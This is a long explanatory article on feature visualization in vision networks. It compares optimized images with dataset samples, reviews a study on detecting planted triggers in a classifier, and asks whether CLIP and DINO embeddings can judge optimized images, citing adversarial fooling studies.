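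A single optimized image is still easy to misread. The image for one neuron in *Feature Visualization* (mixed4a, unit 143) had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then optimized several images together, with an extra term in the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Dataset images broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. However, the extra term can introduce unrelated details, including eyes. Reaching a convincing explanation took both optimized and dataset images.

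Another advantage is that optimization needs no collection of images to search, which helps if a company has released a network but not its training data. The methods above do use some statistics from the dataset. Erhan and colleagues set the length of their images to the dataset average, and the colour adjustment in *Feature Visualization* uses measurements from the training images. But a few summary statistics are much easier to share than a million photographs. Optimization can also answer questions for which a dataset may have no example. For instance, *Feature Visualization* combines a neuron for black-and-white images with one for mosaics and obtains a black-and-white mosaic.

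### Finding planted faults

The boldest claim for the method is that it can reveal features that no available image contains. To test this, researchers need a network with a known feature of this kind. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50. Each fault made the network give a particular wrong answer when an image contained a certain trigger. The triggers were small inserted pictures, changes to the image's style, or everyday objects.

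The researchers used nine methods to produce pictures that might reveal each trigger. They recruited 1,000 people and divided them into ten groups of 100, one for each method and one that saw the pictures from all nine. For each fault, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method raised accuracy above 50%. The group that saw all nine sets of pictures did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

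Activation maximization had mixed results. There was no compelling evidence that the Fourier method, the main technique of *Feature Visualization*, succeeded. Another version, which used a small network to draw the image, was among the four best methods when it targeted the output for the wrong class. Both versions maximized the same output, so how the image was represented made a large difference to what people could learn from it.

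Images for neurons inside the network were less useful than images for the output. Casper and colleagues think that groups of neurons, rather than single ones, usually detect a trigger, and that each neuron's pictures include features that have little to do with the fault. No method worked for the style triggers. The researchers also gave the multiple-choice test to CLIP, which did worse than people and was less consistent. This is a reason for caution about using CLIP to judge optimized images, although matching pictures to triggers is a different task from measuring how similar a neuron's pictures are.

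*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports other teams' attempts to improve on these results. The best method in the original study had led people to the right trigger 49% of the time, and one entry set a new record. Teams could also try to identify the triggers of four further faults, which the organizers had kept secret. Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only one.

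One of the two perfect entries used an image generator to make patches that caused the wrong answer without looking like the wrong class. The other listed concepts in words and measured how strongly each affected the network, without making any pictures. Both also compared the faulty network with a normal one, which a researcher who suspects a fault in a real system may not have.

The entry closest to ordinary activation maximization found three of the four secret triggers. Its developers noticed that maximizing the class score tended to hide subtle features, such as planted faults, behind the stronger features the network had learned for that class. They changed the objective to reduce the problem but did not eliminate it. An optimized image can therefore omit a fault that seriously affects the network.

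Synthesized images can help people find a feature without a photograph of it, though far from reliably. It is still unclear whether they do this better than real dataset images, because none of the nine methods in the original study simply showed people the top ones. Showing those images might have worked quite well for the everyday objects, since photographs contain them. Casper and colleagues also warn that networks tend to learn planted faults very strongly, which may make them easier to find than accidental ones.

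### Stimuli stronger than natural ones

Neuroscientists have used optimized images on real neurons. They can't calculate the gradient of a living cell, so they first build a model of it. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a closed-loop experiment that did this. The researchers showed mice 5,100 photographs from ImageNet while recording thousands of neurons. They trained convolutional networks to predict the responses, used the networks to synthesize new images, and showed those images to the mice while recording the same neurons. This last step is essential because an error in the model might make it respond strongly to an image that doesn't excite the real neuron.

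Three influential studies in 2019 optimized images for biological neurons. Walker and colleagues ran closed-loop experiments on the visual cortex of mice, Bashivan and colleagues used synthesized images to control populations of neurons, and Ponce and colleagues used an image generator to evolve images for visual neurons. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) cites the first two for the finding that optimized patterns can produce stronger responses than anything in the natural distribution. If so, responses above the natural range occur in biological neurons as well as in artificial networks.

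A single strongest image may still be a poor summary of a neuron. In *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, researchers looked for the small change to an image that would most increase a cell's response. For the linear unit above, that change is always in the direction (3, 4), but for some retinal cells the direction depended on the starting image.

Bladon and Bent worked entirely with a model. TRIBE v2 predicts brain activity from the activations of a video network, and they optimized still images to raise its prediction for one brain region at a time. For the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, they report these predicted activations:

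| Image | Predicted activation |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image | 0.339 |

The region's predicted response to the optimized image was about four times its predicted response to the photograph. The exact ratio means little, because zero on this scale is an average level, not zero activity. Measured from the noise images, the response rises by 0.359 for the optimized image and 0.100 for the photograph, a ratio of 3.6. More importantly, the researchers used only one photograph, and the best of a million would be a much tougher comparison. They also did not show any of the images to a person in a scanner, so the result describes only the model's predictions.

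In all five runs, the optimized images contained parts of faces, such as eye-like regions, noses and jaw outlines. But the run with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. A colour version scored 0.343, almost the same as the greyscale image in the table, but had a fine pink and teal texture over the face. Bladon and Bent think this texture raised the prediction through quirks of the video network. They recommend doing several runs and choosing by eye which image to show, instead of taking the one with the highest activation.

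An artificial neuron's activation is calculated exactly, so if an optimized image activates it more than every photograph in the dataset, the dataset doesn't contain the image that activates it most. An optimized image can also rule out an explanation of what the neuron responds to. For example, if an image of bare tracks activates a neuron more than any photograph with a train, the neuron doesn't need a train to respond strongly.

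But a viewer can't tell from the number which part of the image produced it. The visible face might account for most of the activation, or the texture over it might. A researcher can test this by blurring the texture away and measuring how far the activation falls. Even if it barely falls, the network may not process the image as it would a photograph. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Geirhos and colleagues, which found that convolutional networks process synthetic and natural images differently.

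## The in-distribution argument, stated and taken apart

One argument for reference samples concerns the judge encoder rather than the neuron. An encoder's distances may mean little for images unlike its training data. Dreyer and colleagues give this reason briefly in an appendix. How much it matters depends on how they use the encoders.

### How PURE scores a neuron

Dreyer and colleagues examined the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They split the CLIP embeddings of each neuron's 100 crops into two clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points.

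Let $D_{ij}$ be the Euclidean distance between the embeddings of crops $i$ and $j$, and let $c_i$ be the cluster that contains crop $i$. The average distances within and between clusters are

$$\rho^{\text{intra}} = \frac{\sum_{i,\,j\neq i} D_{ij}\,[c_i = c_j]}{\sum_{i,\,j\neq i} [c_i = c_j]}, \qquad \rho^{\text{inter}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} D_{ij}\,[c_i \neq c_j]}{\sum_{i,j} [c_i \neq c_j]}$$

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A large value of $\rho^{\text{inter}} - \rho^{\text{intra}}$ means that the two clusters are well separated, which suggests a polysemantic neuron.

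Suppose a neuron has only four crops, with the single numbers 0, 1, 10 and 11 as their embeddings. The clusters are {0, 1} and {10, 11}. The two crops in each cluster are 1 apart, so $\rho^{\text{intra}}$ is 1. The four pairs between clusters are 10, 11, 9 and 10 apart, so $\rho^{\text{inter}}$ is 10, and the difference is 9.

A positive difference isn't enough to call a neuron polysemantic, because k-means returns two clusters whether or not the data has two groups. For example, it splits the evenly spaced embeddings 0, 1, 2 and 3 into {0, 1} and {2, 3}, with a distance of 1 within clusters and 2 between them. The difference therefore has to be compared across neurons. In ResNet-50, clustering produced groups of more similar pictures for most neurons, but the improvement was larger for a few hundred of the 2,048. Two clusters can also be too few. Neuron 1177 seems to respond to three features,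 and splitting its crops in two barely reduced the distances.

The same two averages can score a split made by another method. Dreyer and colleagues propose a method that calculates how much each neuron in the layer below contributes to the activation on each top image, then clusters the images by these contributions. They compared it with an earlier method from O'Mahony and colleagues, which clusters images by the activations of the neuron's own layer. They also clustered DINOv2 embeddings of the crops as an ideal to aim for, and scored all three methods with CLIP distances. In the four-crop example, the clusters {0, 10} and {1, 11} would have an average distance of 10 within clusters and 5.5 between them, a difference of −4.5.

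The new method separated the crops better than the activation-based one and came close to DINOv2. This held with three, four or five clusters and in all three ResNets. The evaluation relies on two judge encoders, with DINOv2 embeddings used as the target and CLIP embeddings used to compute the score.

### A brief reason with a hedge

Dreyer and colleagues explain in the appendix that they use real samples to keep the pictures "as natural as possible, ideally staying in-distribution" with respect to CLIP and DINO. (They write "DINO" but cite the DINOv2 paper, and their experiments use DINOv2.) The word "ideally" presents staying in-distribution as an aim, and they don't measure how closely their crops resemble either encoder's training data. They also don't compare their crops with optimized images, so their results can't show that optimized images would have given worse scores.

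They would probably have used real samples anyway. Their method sorts a neuron's top images into groups, and the evaluation checks whether the images in a group look alike. Optimized images would need a separate objective for each group, and the similarity of those images wouldn't show whether the method had sorted the real images well.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Researchers use the distance between embeddings to measure how alike a neuron's pictures are.
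2. This distance is trustworthy only for images like the encoder's training data.
3. Optimized images are unlike that data.
4. Cropped real samples are like it.

A researcher who measures similarity with a judge encoder should therefore give it cropped real samples. If a person just looks at the images, no encoder is involved, so the in-distribution argument is no reason to prefer real images or optimized ones.

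The first premise describes a practice that may be mistaken. For example, one neuron seems to respond to triangles, but CLIP separated its pictures of dog ears from its pictures of toy windmills. The second premise is stricter than the argument needs. If an encoder becomes gradually less reliable as images become less familiar, real crops only have to be closer to its training data than optimized images are. And if the encoder works well on all kinds of images, as Oquab and colleagues hope DINOv2 does, the choice between real and optimized images matters less.

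The kind of error an unfamiliar image causes also matters. If an encoder halved every distance, the difference in the four-crop example would go from 9 to 4.5 for the good split and from −4.5 to −2.25 for the bad one, so the good split would still score higher. Since Dreyer and colleagues score all three methods on the same crops, an error of this kind wouldn't change their ranking. An uneven error could change it, for example if an encoder reacted mainly to the noise in optimized images. It might then place all four at almost the same point, and a neuron for dogs and mazes would look monosemantic.

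### In-distribution for which network?

An image is in-distribution for a particular network if it resembles the images that network was trained on, including any crops or colour changes applied during training. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset is in-distribution for a network trained on MNIST, but not for CLIP. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images that resembled MNIST digits.

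An image can be in-distribution even if the network never trained on it. Oquab and colleagues removed near-duplicates of benchmark test images from the web images they collected for DINOv2, but a test photograph of a beagle can still be in-distribution because the training data has plenty of other photographs of dogs.

Being in-distribution is also different from looking natural. Handwritten digits look ordinary, but CLIP's training data contained almost none. Digitally rendered text is common in that data, so a screenshot of a paragraph is in-distribution for CLIP even though it isn't a natural image in the usual sense. A completely black image may be in-distribution too. When Radford and colleagues looked for overlap between the training data and a set of videos, many of the matches were black frames from transitions between scenes.

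A picture is faithful to a neuron if it shows what drives the activation, and an in-distribution picture may not be faithful. Suppose a neuron responds only to railway tracks. A whole photograph of a train on tracks is in-distribution for CLIP, but it doesn't make clear whether the neuron responds to the train or the tracks. An optimized image might show only tracks, yet look like nothing in CLIP's training data.

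In practice it is hard to check whether an image is in-distribution. A researcher would need the training data and a way to measure resemblance, and the usual measure is the distance between embeddings, which is the very thing in doubt. For CLIP, outsiders can't even start. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the dataset is not public, and that most attempts to reproduce CLIP therefore use open collections such as LAION-400M and LAION-5B. The best available evidence is what the developers wrote about how they gathered and altered their images:

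| Encoder | Training images | Changes during training |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million captioned images from the internet | One random square crop of the resized image |
| DINO | ImageNet | Crops of 224 and 96 pixels, colour changes, blur, solarization |
| DINOv2 | 142 million, mostly web images similar to those in curated datasets | Crops of 224 and 98 pixels, some patches hidden from the student |
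| DINOv3 | 1,689 million from Instagram, plus other sets including ImageNet | Crops of 256 and 112 pixels, some patches hidden from the student |

Solarization inverts the brighter values in an image, so that a white sky turns dark.

### Are optimized images unlike the training data?

For CLIP, optimized images are almost certainly out of distribution. Radford and colleagues built the dataset by searching for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, starting from common words in the English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Some optimized images are on the web, in articles such as *Feature Visualization*. But even if they made up all 20,000 pairs for one query, they would be only 0.005% of the dataset. Radford and colleagues also call it naive to assume that a dataset as large and varied as theirs makes all images effectively in-distribution.

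The selection process for DINOv2's training images tended to exclude unusual pictures. Oquab and colleagues started from 1.2 billion web images and several curated datasets, including ImageNet and Google Landmarks. For each image in a large curated dataset, they typically took the four web images with the most similar embeddings. For a small dataset, they sampled from the clusters of web images that its images fell into. A web image of swirling eyes and fur would enter the training data only if its embedding was close to that of a curated photograph.

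DINOv3 is a less clear-cut case. Siméoni and colleagues grouped about 17 billion Instagram images into five levels of clusters, from 200 million small ones to 25,000 large ones. They then sampled from the clusters in a balanced way, which gives rare kinds of image a larger share than they have in the original collection. If Instagram users post much psychedelic digital art, DINOv3 may have been trained on more of it than the earlier encoders were. Such art is still very different from an image optimized for one neuron.

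An optimized image can differ from an encoder's training images in several ways, and the changes made to those images during training cover only some of them. Odd colours alone probably don't take an image far out of distribution for DINO, because Caron and colleagues randomly changed the colours of their training images. CLIP's training included no such changes, so it covered only the odd colours that occur in web images. DINO's colour changes and solarization don't add the fine noise that plain gradient ascent produces, and blurring removes fine patterns. Optimizing with a natural image prior, a constraint or model that keeps the image close to real photographs, should bring it closer to the training images of all four encoders. The third premise is therefore safe for noisy optimized images, but it can't be taken for granted for every method.

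### Are cropped samples like it?

The crops in *PURE* come from ImageNet, so their content is about as familiar as possible. Caron and colleagues trained the original DINO on ImageNet alone, and DINOv2's data includes it. In DINOv3's training, one batch in ten came entirely from ImageNet-1k, the version with 1,000 classes. The queries for CLIP's dataset covered all the entries in WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its class names, though the dataset wasn't built around ImageNet.

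The act of cropping is familiar to these encoders too, though the details differ. *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization* (2025) describes the DINO procedure formally. From an image of height $H$ and width $W$, the computer cuts a rectangle with a fraction $p$ of the area,

$$H_{\text{crop}}\,W_{\text{crop}} = p\,H\,W$$

and resizes it to a square of $S$ by $S$ pixels, which it divides into $(S/P)^2$ patches of width $P$. Large crops have larger values of both $p$ and $S$ than small ones. In DINOv2, where patches are 14 pixels wide, a small crop gives 49 patches and a large one 256.

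DINO-type encoders are better prepared for small crops than CLIP because they are trained on them, whereas CLIP's training has no separate set of small crops. Very small crops can be a problem for both.

Suppose a neuron responds to a dog's nose that fills a 28-pixel square in a 224-by-224-pixel image. The square covers only 1.6% of the image, while the small crops in Caron and colleagues cover at least 5%. Enlarging the square to 224 pixels blurs it, because every original pixel is stretched eightfold in each direction, and each DINOv2 patch then spans less than two original pixels per side. The enlarged crop also shows a tiny area at full input size. In DINO training, small areas are shown as small inputs, and full-size inputs typically show more than half of the image.

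Two changes would bring such a crop closer to the training data. The researcher can cut it from the original photograph, which often has more pixels than the resized copy that the studied network receives. In a 500 by 375 pixel photograph, a square covering 5% of the area is about 97 pixels wide, so it needs almost no enlargement to become a small training crop. If the encoder is DINOv2, the researcher can also give it the crop at 98 pixels instead of 224.

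It is unclear whether CLIP trained on many blurred enlargements. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* reports that developers of CLIP-style datasets typically discard very small images, but Radford and colleagues describe their own pairs as unfiltered. When they searched their training data for copies of test images, their duplicate detector often wrongly matched pictures of small objects, such as birds or planes, in CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. The detector was a separate tool, so its errors aren't direct evidence about CLIP's embeddings. But if a judge encoder made the same mistake, it would place different tiny crops too close together, and neurons that respond to small details would look more monosemantic than they are.

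Tiny crops are probably uncommon in *PURE* because the low threshold keeps much of the surroundings. Raising the threshold to remove more background would make tiny crops more common and the pictures less like the training data.

### What a mask adds

Dreyer and colleagues didn't mask the pictures they gave the encoders. Masks darken everything outside the relevant area, and the researchers said this "could introduce out-of-distribution data", but they didn't test it.

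Evidence comes from work on segmentation, where a program divides an image into regions and names each one. In *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Mask-adapted CLIP* (2022), the program crops tightly around each region, blanks out the background, resizes the crop and uses CLIP to choose the word that fits best. The paper found that CLIP does not work well on these images. Its explanation is that CLIP learned from natural images with little augmentation, and the blank areas make masked images too different. This is almost word for word the in-distribution argument. *Open-Vocabulary Segmentation with Semantic-Assisted Calibration* (2023) reports a similar loss and adds that the shape of the masked area can interfere with CLIP's prediction. For example, masking a plane in a photograph of the sky leaves a plane-shaped hole.

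*Learning to Generate Text-grounded Mask for Open-world Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion. It found that masking images tended to improve their CLIP scores with matching texts, especially when the backgrounds were complicated. It compared only a few example images, so it doesn't overturn the other two findings. But the result makes sense, because a mask removes distractions as well as adding an unfamiliar black area, and which effect is larger can depend on the image.

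All three papers measure how well CLIP matches an image to words. A neuron's score instead depends on distances between images, so masks could distort it in a different way. If all 100 crops have large black areas, that shared feature might make their embeddings more similar. Neurons that respond to small details would have the most black in their crops, so they could seem more monosemantic than neurons that respond to whole scenes, which could change the ranking. Leaving the masks out was a sensible precaution, even without a test.

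Oquab and colleagues hid patches from the student when training DINOv2, but they replaced each hidden patch with a special token that marks it as missing. A black area made of ordinary pixels gives the encoder no such signal and looks like a black object in the scene, so this training gives little reason to expect DINOv2 to cope with black masks.

### Images from a microscope

All of this assumes that the studied network and the judge encoder learned from similar images. That is roughly true for ImageNet classifiers and CLIP, but many networks work with very different images. In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on more than 100,000 microscope images of human nerve cells, grown from stem cells of healthy people and of patients with inherited Parkinson's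 disease. Each image had three channels, for fluorescent markers of the nucleus, the mitochondria and the lysosomes. The network learned to tell healthy cells from those with three types of mutation.

All of these images are in-distribution for the network that Park and colleagues studied, but they may not be for CLIP. The web contains some captioned microscope images, but probably few with this combination of markers. CLIP might place all of them close together because they all show fluorescent cells on a black background. Every neuron in the studied network would then appear monosemantic, however varied its top images looked to a biologist.

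Here the fourth premise is false, or at least doubtful, because both real and optimized images could be outside the judge encoder's training distribution. The argument therefore no longer gives a reason to prefer real samples. Park and colleagues made optimized images for the features they found with a sparse autoencoder, and report that these showed recognizable structures, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus. They looked at the images directly, so it didn't matter whether CLIP could have compared them.

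Switching from CLIP to a newer general encoder may not solve the problem. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) describes DINOv3's features for CT scans as high-quality, but mentions a performance gap in specialized domains and recommends adapting the features to them. A more thorough remedy is to train a judge encoder on images from the relevant domain. The DINO recipe suits this well because it needs no captions, and Siméoni and colleagues applied theirs to satellite images. However, 100,000 images is a small dataset compared with DINOv2's 142 million. A judge trained on the same images as the studied network could also pick up the same quirks, such as a sensitivity to one microscope's lighting.

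### Photorealistic generated images

A text-to-image model can produce a picture of empty railway tracks that most people would take for a photograph. This synthetic picture may well be in-distribution for CLIP, since the generator and CLIP both learn from captioned images. DINOv3's Instagram data may even include generated images. The in-distribution argument is therefore a reason to choose a generated image over a blurred enlargement of a 28-pixel crop from a real one, if the generated image more closely resembles CLIP's training data.

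A generated image can look realistic and still be out of distribution, because the generator may leave fine patterns that people don't notice but an encoder reacts to. Even an image well within CLIP's training distribution may have nothing to do with the neuron. The generator worked from a text description, so the researcher still has to run the image through the studied network and check whether the neuron responds.

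## How CLIP and DINO respond to images unlike their training data

The in-distribution argument assumes that distances between embeddings become unreliable for images unlike an encoder's training data. Researchers have shown that CLIP-type and DINO-type encoders can both fail badly on such images when the images are designed to cause errors. There is much less evidence on whether they fail on a neuron's optimized images, which are not designed for that purpose.

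### Nearly blank images that match a chosen target

In the most extreme test, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (*SPOOK*, 2026) changed a small number of colour values in a white image to bring its embedding closer to a chosen target. For OpenCLIP, a family of openly released CLIP-type models, the targets were captions such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel", one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For DINOv3, each target was the average embedding of 50 photographs of a class. The finished images look like blank pages with scattered coloured dots.

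The researchers then compared each dotted image with all 1,000 targets:

| | OpenCLIP (captions) | DINOv3 (averaged photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values changed | 0.29% | 0.61% |
| Intended target ranked first | 94.1% | 85.8% |
| Intended target in the top five | 98.5% | 94.9% |
| Mean similarity to target, white image | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Mean similarity to target, dotted image | 0.33 | 0.54 |
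| Mean similarity to target, real photographs | 0.27 | 0.58 |

In OpenCLIP, the dotted images were, on average, closer to their captions than real photographs of the class were. The effect also appeared in two DINOv3 models, where the intended target came first 96.5% of the time in the smaller model and 72.5% in the larger one.

Changing the same number of values at random doesn't produce this result. The intended target then came first 0.1% of the time, which is what chance would give. Success also depended on the background, falling to 35.3% for OpenCLIP and 69.4% for DINOv3 on black, and to 0.1% for both on random noise.

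Two results count against the idea that the dots form a faint sketch of the spaniel that people can't make out. In one test, the researchers gradually blended each dotted image into a real photograph of its target. If the dotted image and the photograph matched the target for the same reason, the similarity should have stayed high throughout, but it often dropped sharply and recovered only as the photograph came to dominate the blend. The drop is not very surprising, because the dotted images are fragile. A sketch should survive a slight crop, but in a check on 64 targets, cropping away the outer edge of the image cut OpenCLIP's success from 93.8% to 4.7%.

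Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a similar weakness in CLIP. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, they made single images that each matched many captions. One unrecognizable image had a cosine similarity of about 0.54 with each of ten titles of famous artworks. The artworks scored only 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles, and an image of plain noise scored 0.12 to 0.18. The optimization started from a random image, so the failure on noisy backgrounds in the later study probably occurred because that study allowed only a few edits.

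Freiberger and colleagues link the weakness to a gap between CLIP's image embeddings and its text embeddings, which occupy different regions of the shared space. A photograph and a well-fitting caption typically have a similarity of only about 0.3, so an unnatural image can get closer to the captions than any photograph does.

A judge encoder compares pictures with other pictures, so this gap shouldn't affect it, and the 94.1% probably overstates the danger for CLIP. When Gupta and colleagues used image embeddings as the OpenCLIP targets, the intended target ranked first only 27.8% of the time, but the mean similarity to it doubled from 0.31 to 0.62. A high similarity with a poor rank suggests that the dotted image had moved closer to many photographs, which would also mislead anyone measuring how similar pictures are. The DINOv3 result also involved no text.

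### Images made for another network

In both studies, the researchers optimized the images against the same encoder that scored them. This is the main objection to applying the results to neuron visualizations, because there researchers optimize the image for the network they are studying and use the judge encoder only to score the finished image.

The dotted images lose nearly all their effect when a different encoder processes them. DINOv3 ranked the intended target first for 0.6% of the images that Gupta and colleagues made for OpenCLIP, and OpenCLIP did so for 0.2% of the images made for DINOv3. Even between two OpenCLIP models with different patch sizes, the rates were only 1.1% and 0.4%. The study therefore shows that embedding distances can fail badly far from the training data, but it doesn't establish that they fail when CLIP compares images optimized for a ResNet neuron.

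The objection is weaker if the model used to compare the images is also the network being studied. Researchers do study these encoders' features. For example, *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) examines sparse autoencoder features from CLIP, DINOv3 and BLIP2, another model that combines images and text. If someone optimized images for a feature inside CLIP and then compared them using the same CLIP model, the setup would be much closer to that of the two fooling studies.

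Weak transfer also doesn't guarantee that the second encoder handles the image well. For a dotted image made for DINOv3, the median rank of the right caption in OpenCLIP was 449 out of 1,000. This is arguably correct, since nobody can see a spaniel in the dots. But OpenCLIP still has to give the image some embedding, and we can't tell much from one caption's low rank about which other images have similar embeddings.

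### CLIP's scores for optimized images

Tests in which CLIP classifies images optimized for other networks give more direct evidence. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) ran such a test in *VITAL* on several methods, including their own, which makes an image's activations resemble those of real images. They optimized images for the output units of ImageNet classifiers, and CLIP then had to pick the right class from the 1,000 class names. Guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time.

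The table gives the share of images that the studied network and CLIP each assigned to the intended class. DenseNet-121 is another convolutional network, and DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses activation statistics.

| Images | ResNet-50 itself | CLIP | DenseNet-121 itself | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.11% | – | 70.64% |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% | 99.93% | 58.70% |
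| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 29.90% | 100.00% | 10.00% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% | 9.20% | 9.33% |
| Fourier | 21.30% | 6.73% | 15.53% | 4.87% |

CLIP did almost as well on the VITAL images for ResNet-50 as on photographs. For one vision transformer, ViT-L/16, it did slightly better on the VITAL images, at 68.17% against 64.78%. CLIP can therefore recognize some optimized images, but how well it does so depends greatly on the method used to make them.

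The low scores are harder to interpret, since CLIP may fail on a Fourier image because the image is unlike its training data or because it doesn't show the class. ResNet-50 assigned only about a fifth of the Fourier images to the intended class, even though the researchers had optimized them for that class's output. The DeepInversion images are more informative, since DenseNet-121 classified all of them as intended and CLIP only a tenth. But Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognize a dog in DeepInversion's images of dogs. If people can't see the dog either, CLIP may score low because the images don't show the class clearly.

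The supplement to *VITAL* gives weak evidence that CLIP and people can disagree about how readable an image is. When the researchers made MACO images at 1,024 pixels instead of 224, they found the larger ones easier for people to read, but CLIP's accuracy on the ResNet-50 images fell from 12.87% to 1.60%. The evidence is weak because the researchers relied on a subjective impression of readability rather than measuring it, and because ResNet-50's own accuracy also fell, from 29.43% to 2.10%.

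Ordinary classifiers can do much better on MACO images than CLIP did. MACO holds the strength of each spatial frequency at its average for natural images. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They made 500 images for the output units of each of three networks and gave them to six other classifiers. For images made for ResNetV2, the six classifiers' accuracy was 82% to 97% with MACO and 20% to 64% with the Fourier method. For images made for a vision transformer, it was 48% to 84% with MACO and 25% to 62% with the Fourier method.

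These figures can't be compared directly with CLIP's. All six classifiers choose among ImageNet classes, as the studied networks do, and may share some of their quirks. The MACO images may also have differed in quality between the two papers, since ResNet-50 recognized fewer than a third of the ones Görgün and colleagues made for it. The results do show that patterns optimized for one network, unlike the dots, can be recognizable to others.

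All of these images target output units, which correspond to whole classes. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, come closer to visualizing a neuron inside a network. For each photograph, they found the six sparse autoencoder features that contributed most to a classifier's prediction and used MACO to make one image for all six. CLIP then scored the image against a caption that named the class and listed three visual details, such as "whisker spots" for a cat.

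Across five classifiers, the optimized images scored 0.23 to 0.24 and the original photographs scored 0.31 to 0.32, each set with details chosen to fit it. One would expect the optimized images to score lower if CLIP handles MACO images poorly, but also if it handles them perfectly, because a picture of whiskers fits a caption about a cat less well than a photograph of the whole animal does.

Yamauchi and colleagues also scored captions with randomly chosen details about the same class. Captions with fitting details scored higher than these by an average of about 0.007 on the optimized images and 0.009 on the photographs. CLIP thus seems to retain some ability to distinguish better from worse descriptions of optimized images, although both margins are small.

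None of these tests compares a neuron's pictures with each other, and the published scores that do use real images. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) averages cosine similarity over pairs of images from a large set, giving more weight to images that activate the neuron strongly. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* averages the similarity of a neuron's top five images from a dataset. A search found no study that computes such a score on both reference samples and optimized images, although one may exist.

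### Which way the error could go

If a judge encoder responds badly to optimized images, the neurons visualized with those images could look more or less monosemantic than they are. For example, a hypothetical encoder represents the content of a dog picture as (1, 0) and that of a maze picture as (0, 1). Two dog pictures then have a cosine similarity of 1, and a dog picture and a maze picture have a similarity of 0.

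Now suppose every optimized image contains the same checkerboard pattern, which adds a third number, 2, to every embedding. The dog becomes (1, 0, 2) and the maze (0, 1, 2). Their similarity rises to 0.8, although the pattern is all they share. If each image instead has its own random noise, which adds 2 in a direction no other image shares, two dogs become (1, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 2), and their similarity falls to 0.2.

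| Artefact | Two dogs | Dog and maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Shared pattern | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Individual noise | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.44 |

In every row, the two dogs are still more alike than the dog and the maze, but this order can reverse if the artefacts differ from neuron to neuron. For example, a polysemantic neuron's images of a dog and a maze could have a similarity of 0.8 because they share a strong pattern, while a monosemantic neuron's two images of dogs could have a similarity of 0.2 because they are noisy.

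The choice of distance also matters. Adding the same numbers to two embeddings doesn't change the Euclidean distance between them, so the dog and the maze stay 1.41 apart however strong the shared pattern is. If the researcher first scales the embeddings to length 1, the distance shrinks to 0.63. The formula Dreyer and colleagues use doesn't scale the embeddings, so a shared pattern of this simple kind wouldn't affect it, but individual noise would, because it moves the two dogs from 0 to 2.83 apart. A real encoder is unlikely to keep content and artefacts so separate, and a strong pattern might also weaken its response to the content.

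A result from Görgün and colleagues gives some evidence for the shared-pattern error. They made a two-dimensional map of second-to-last-layer activations for images of five dog breeds. Real photographs formed five separate clusters, while Fourier images of all five breeds fell on a single point, far from any photograph. If a judge encoder responded the same way, neurons for different breeds would all seem to show the same thing. But these activations came from a classifier, not from CLIP or DINO, and two-dimensional maps of this kind can distort distances.

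A judge encoder can also make neurons look more monosemantic than they are when all the images are real. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* found that CLIP had the highest values of an existing monosemanticity score in every case. It attributes this to embeddings that mostly point in similar directions, which can raise the score whether or not a feature's images belong together. Optimized images that share a pattern could add to this effect.

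### An experiment that would settle it

A good test needs pictures whose correct grouping is known in advance. A researcher could get these from the output units of an ImageNet classifier, because each unit stands for one class. For each of 50 classes, the researcher could collect 20 cropped photographs and 20 optimized images from each of three methods: the Fourier method, MACO and VITAL. Twenty pictures of one class would stand in for a monosemantic neuron, and ten pictures from each of two unrelated classes would stand in for a polysemantic one. Mixing the pictures by hand ensures that both classes appear, whereas the optimized images for a real polysemantic neuron may all show the same feature.

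CLIP and DINOv2 would then score every set. The main result would be how often each encoder gives a single-class set a higher similarity score than a mixed set made by the same method. If that rate is close to 100% for photographs but close to 50% for Fourier images, there is a problem with the Fourier images.

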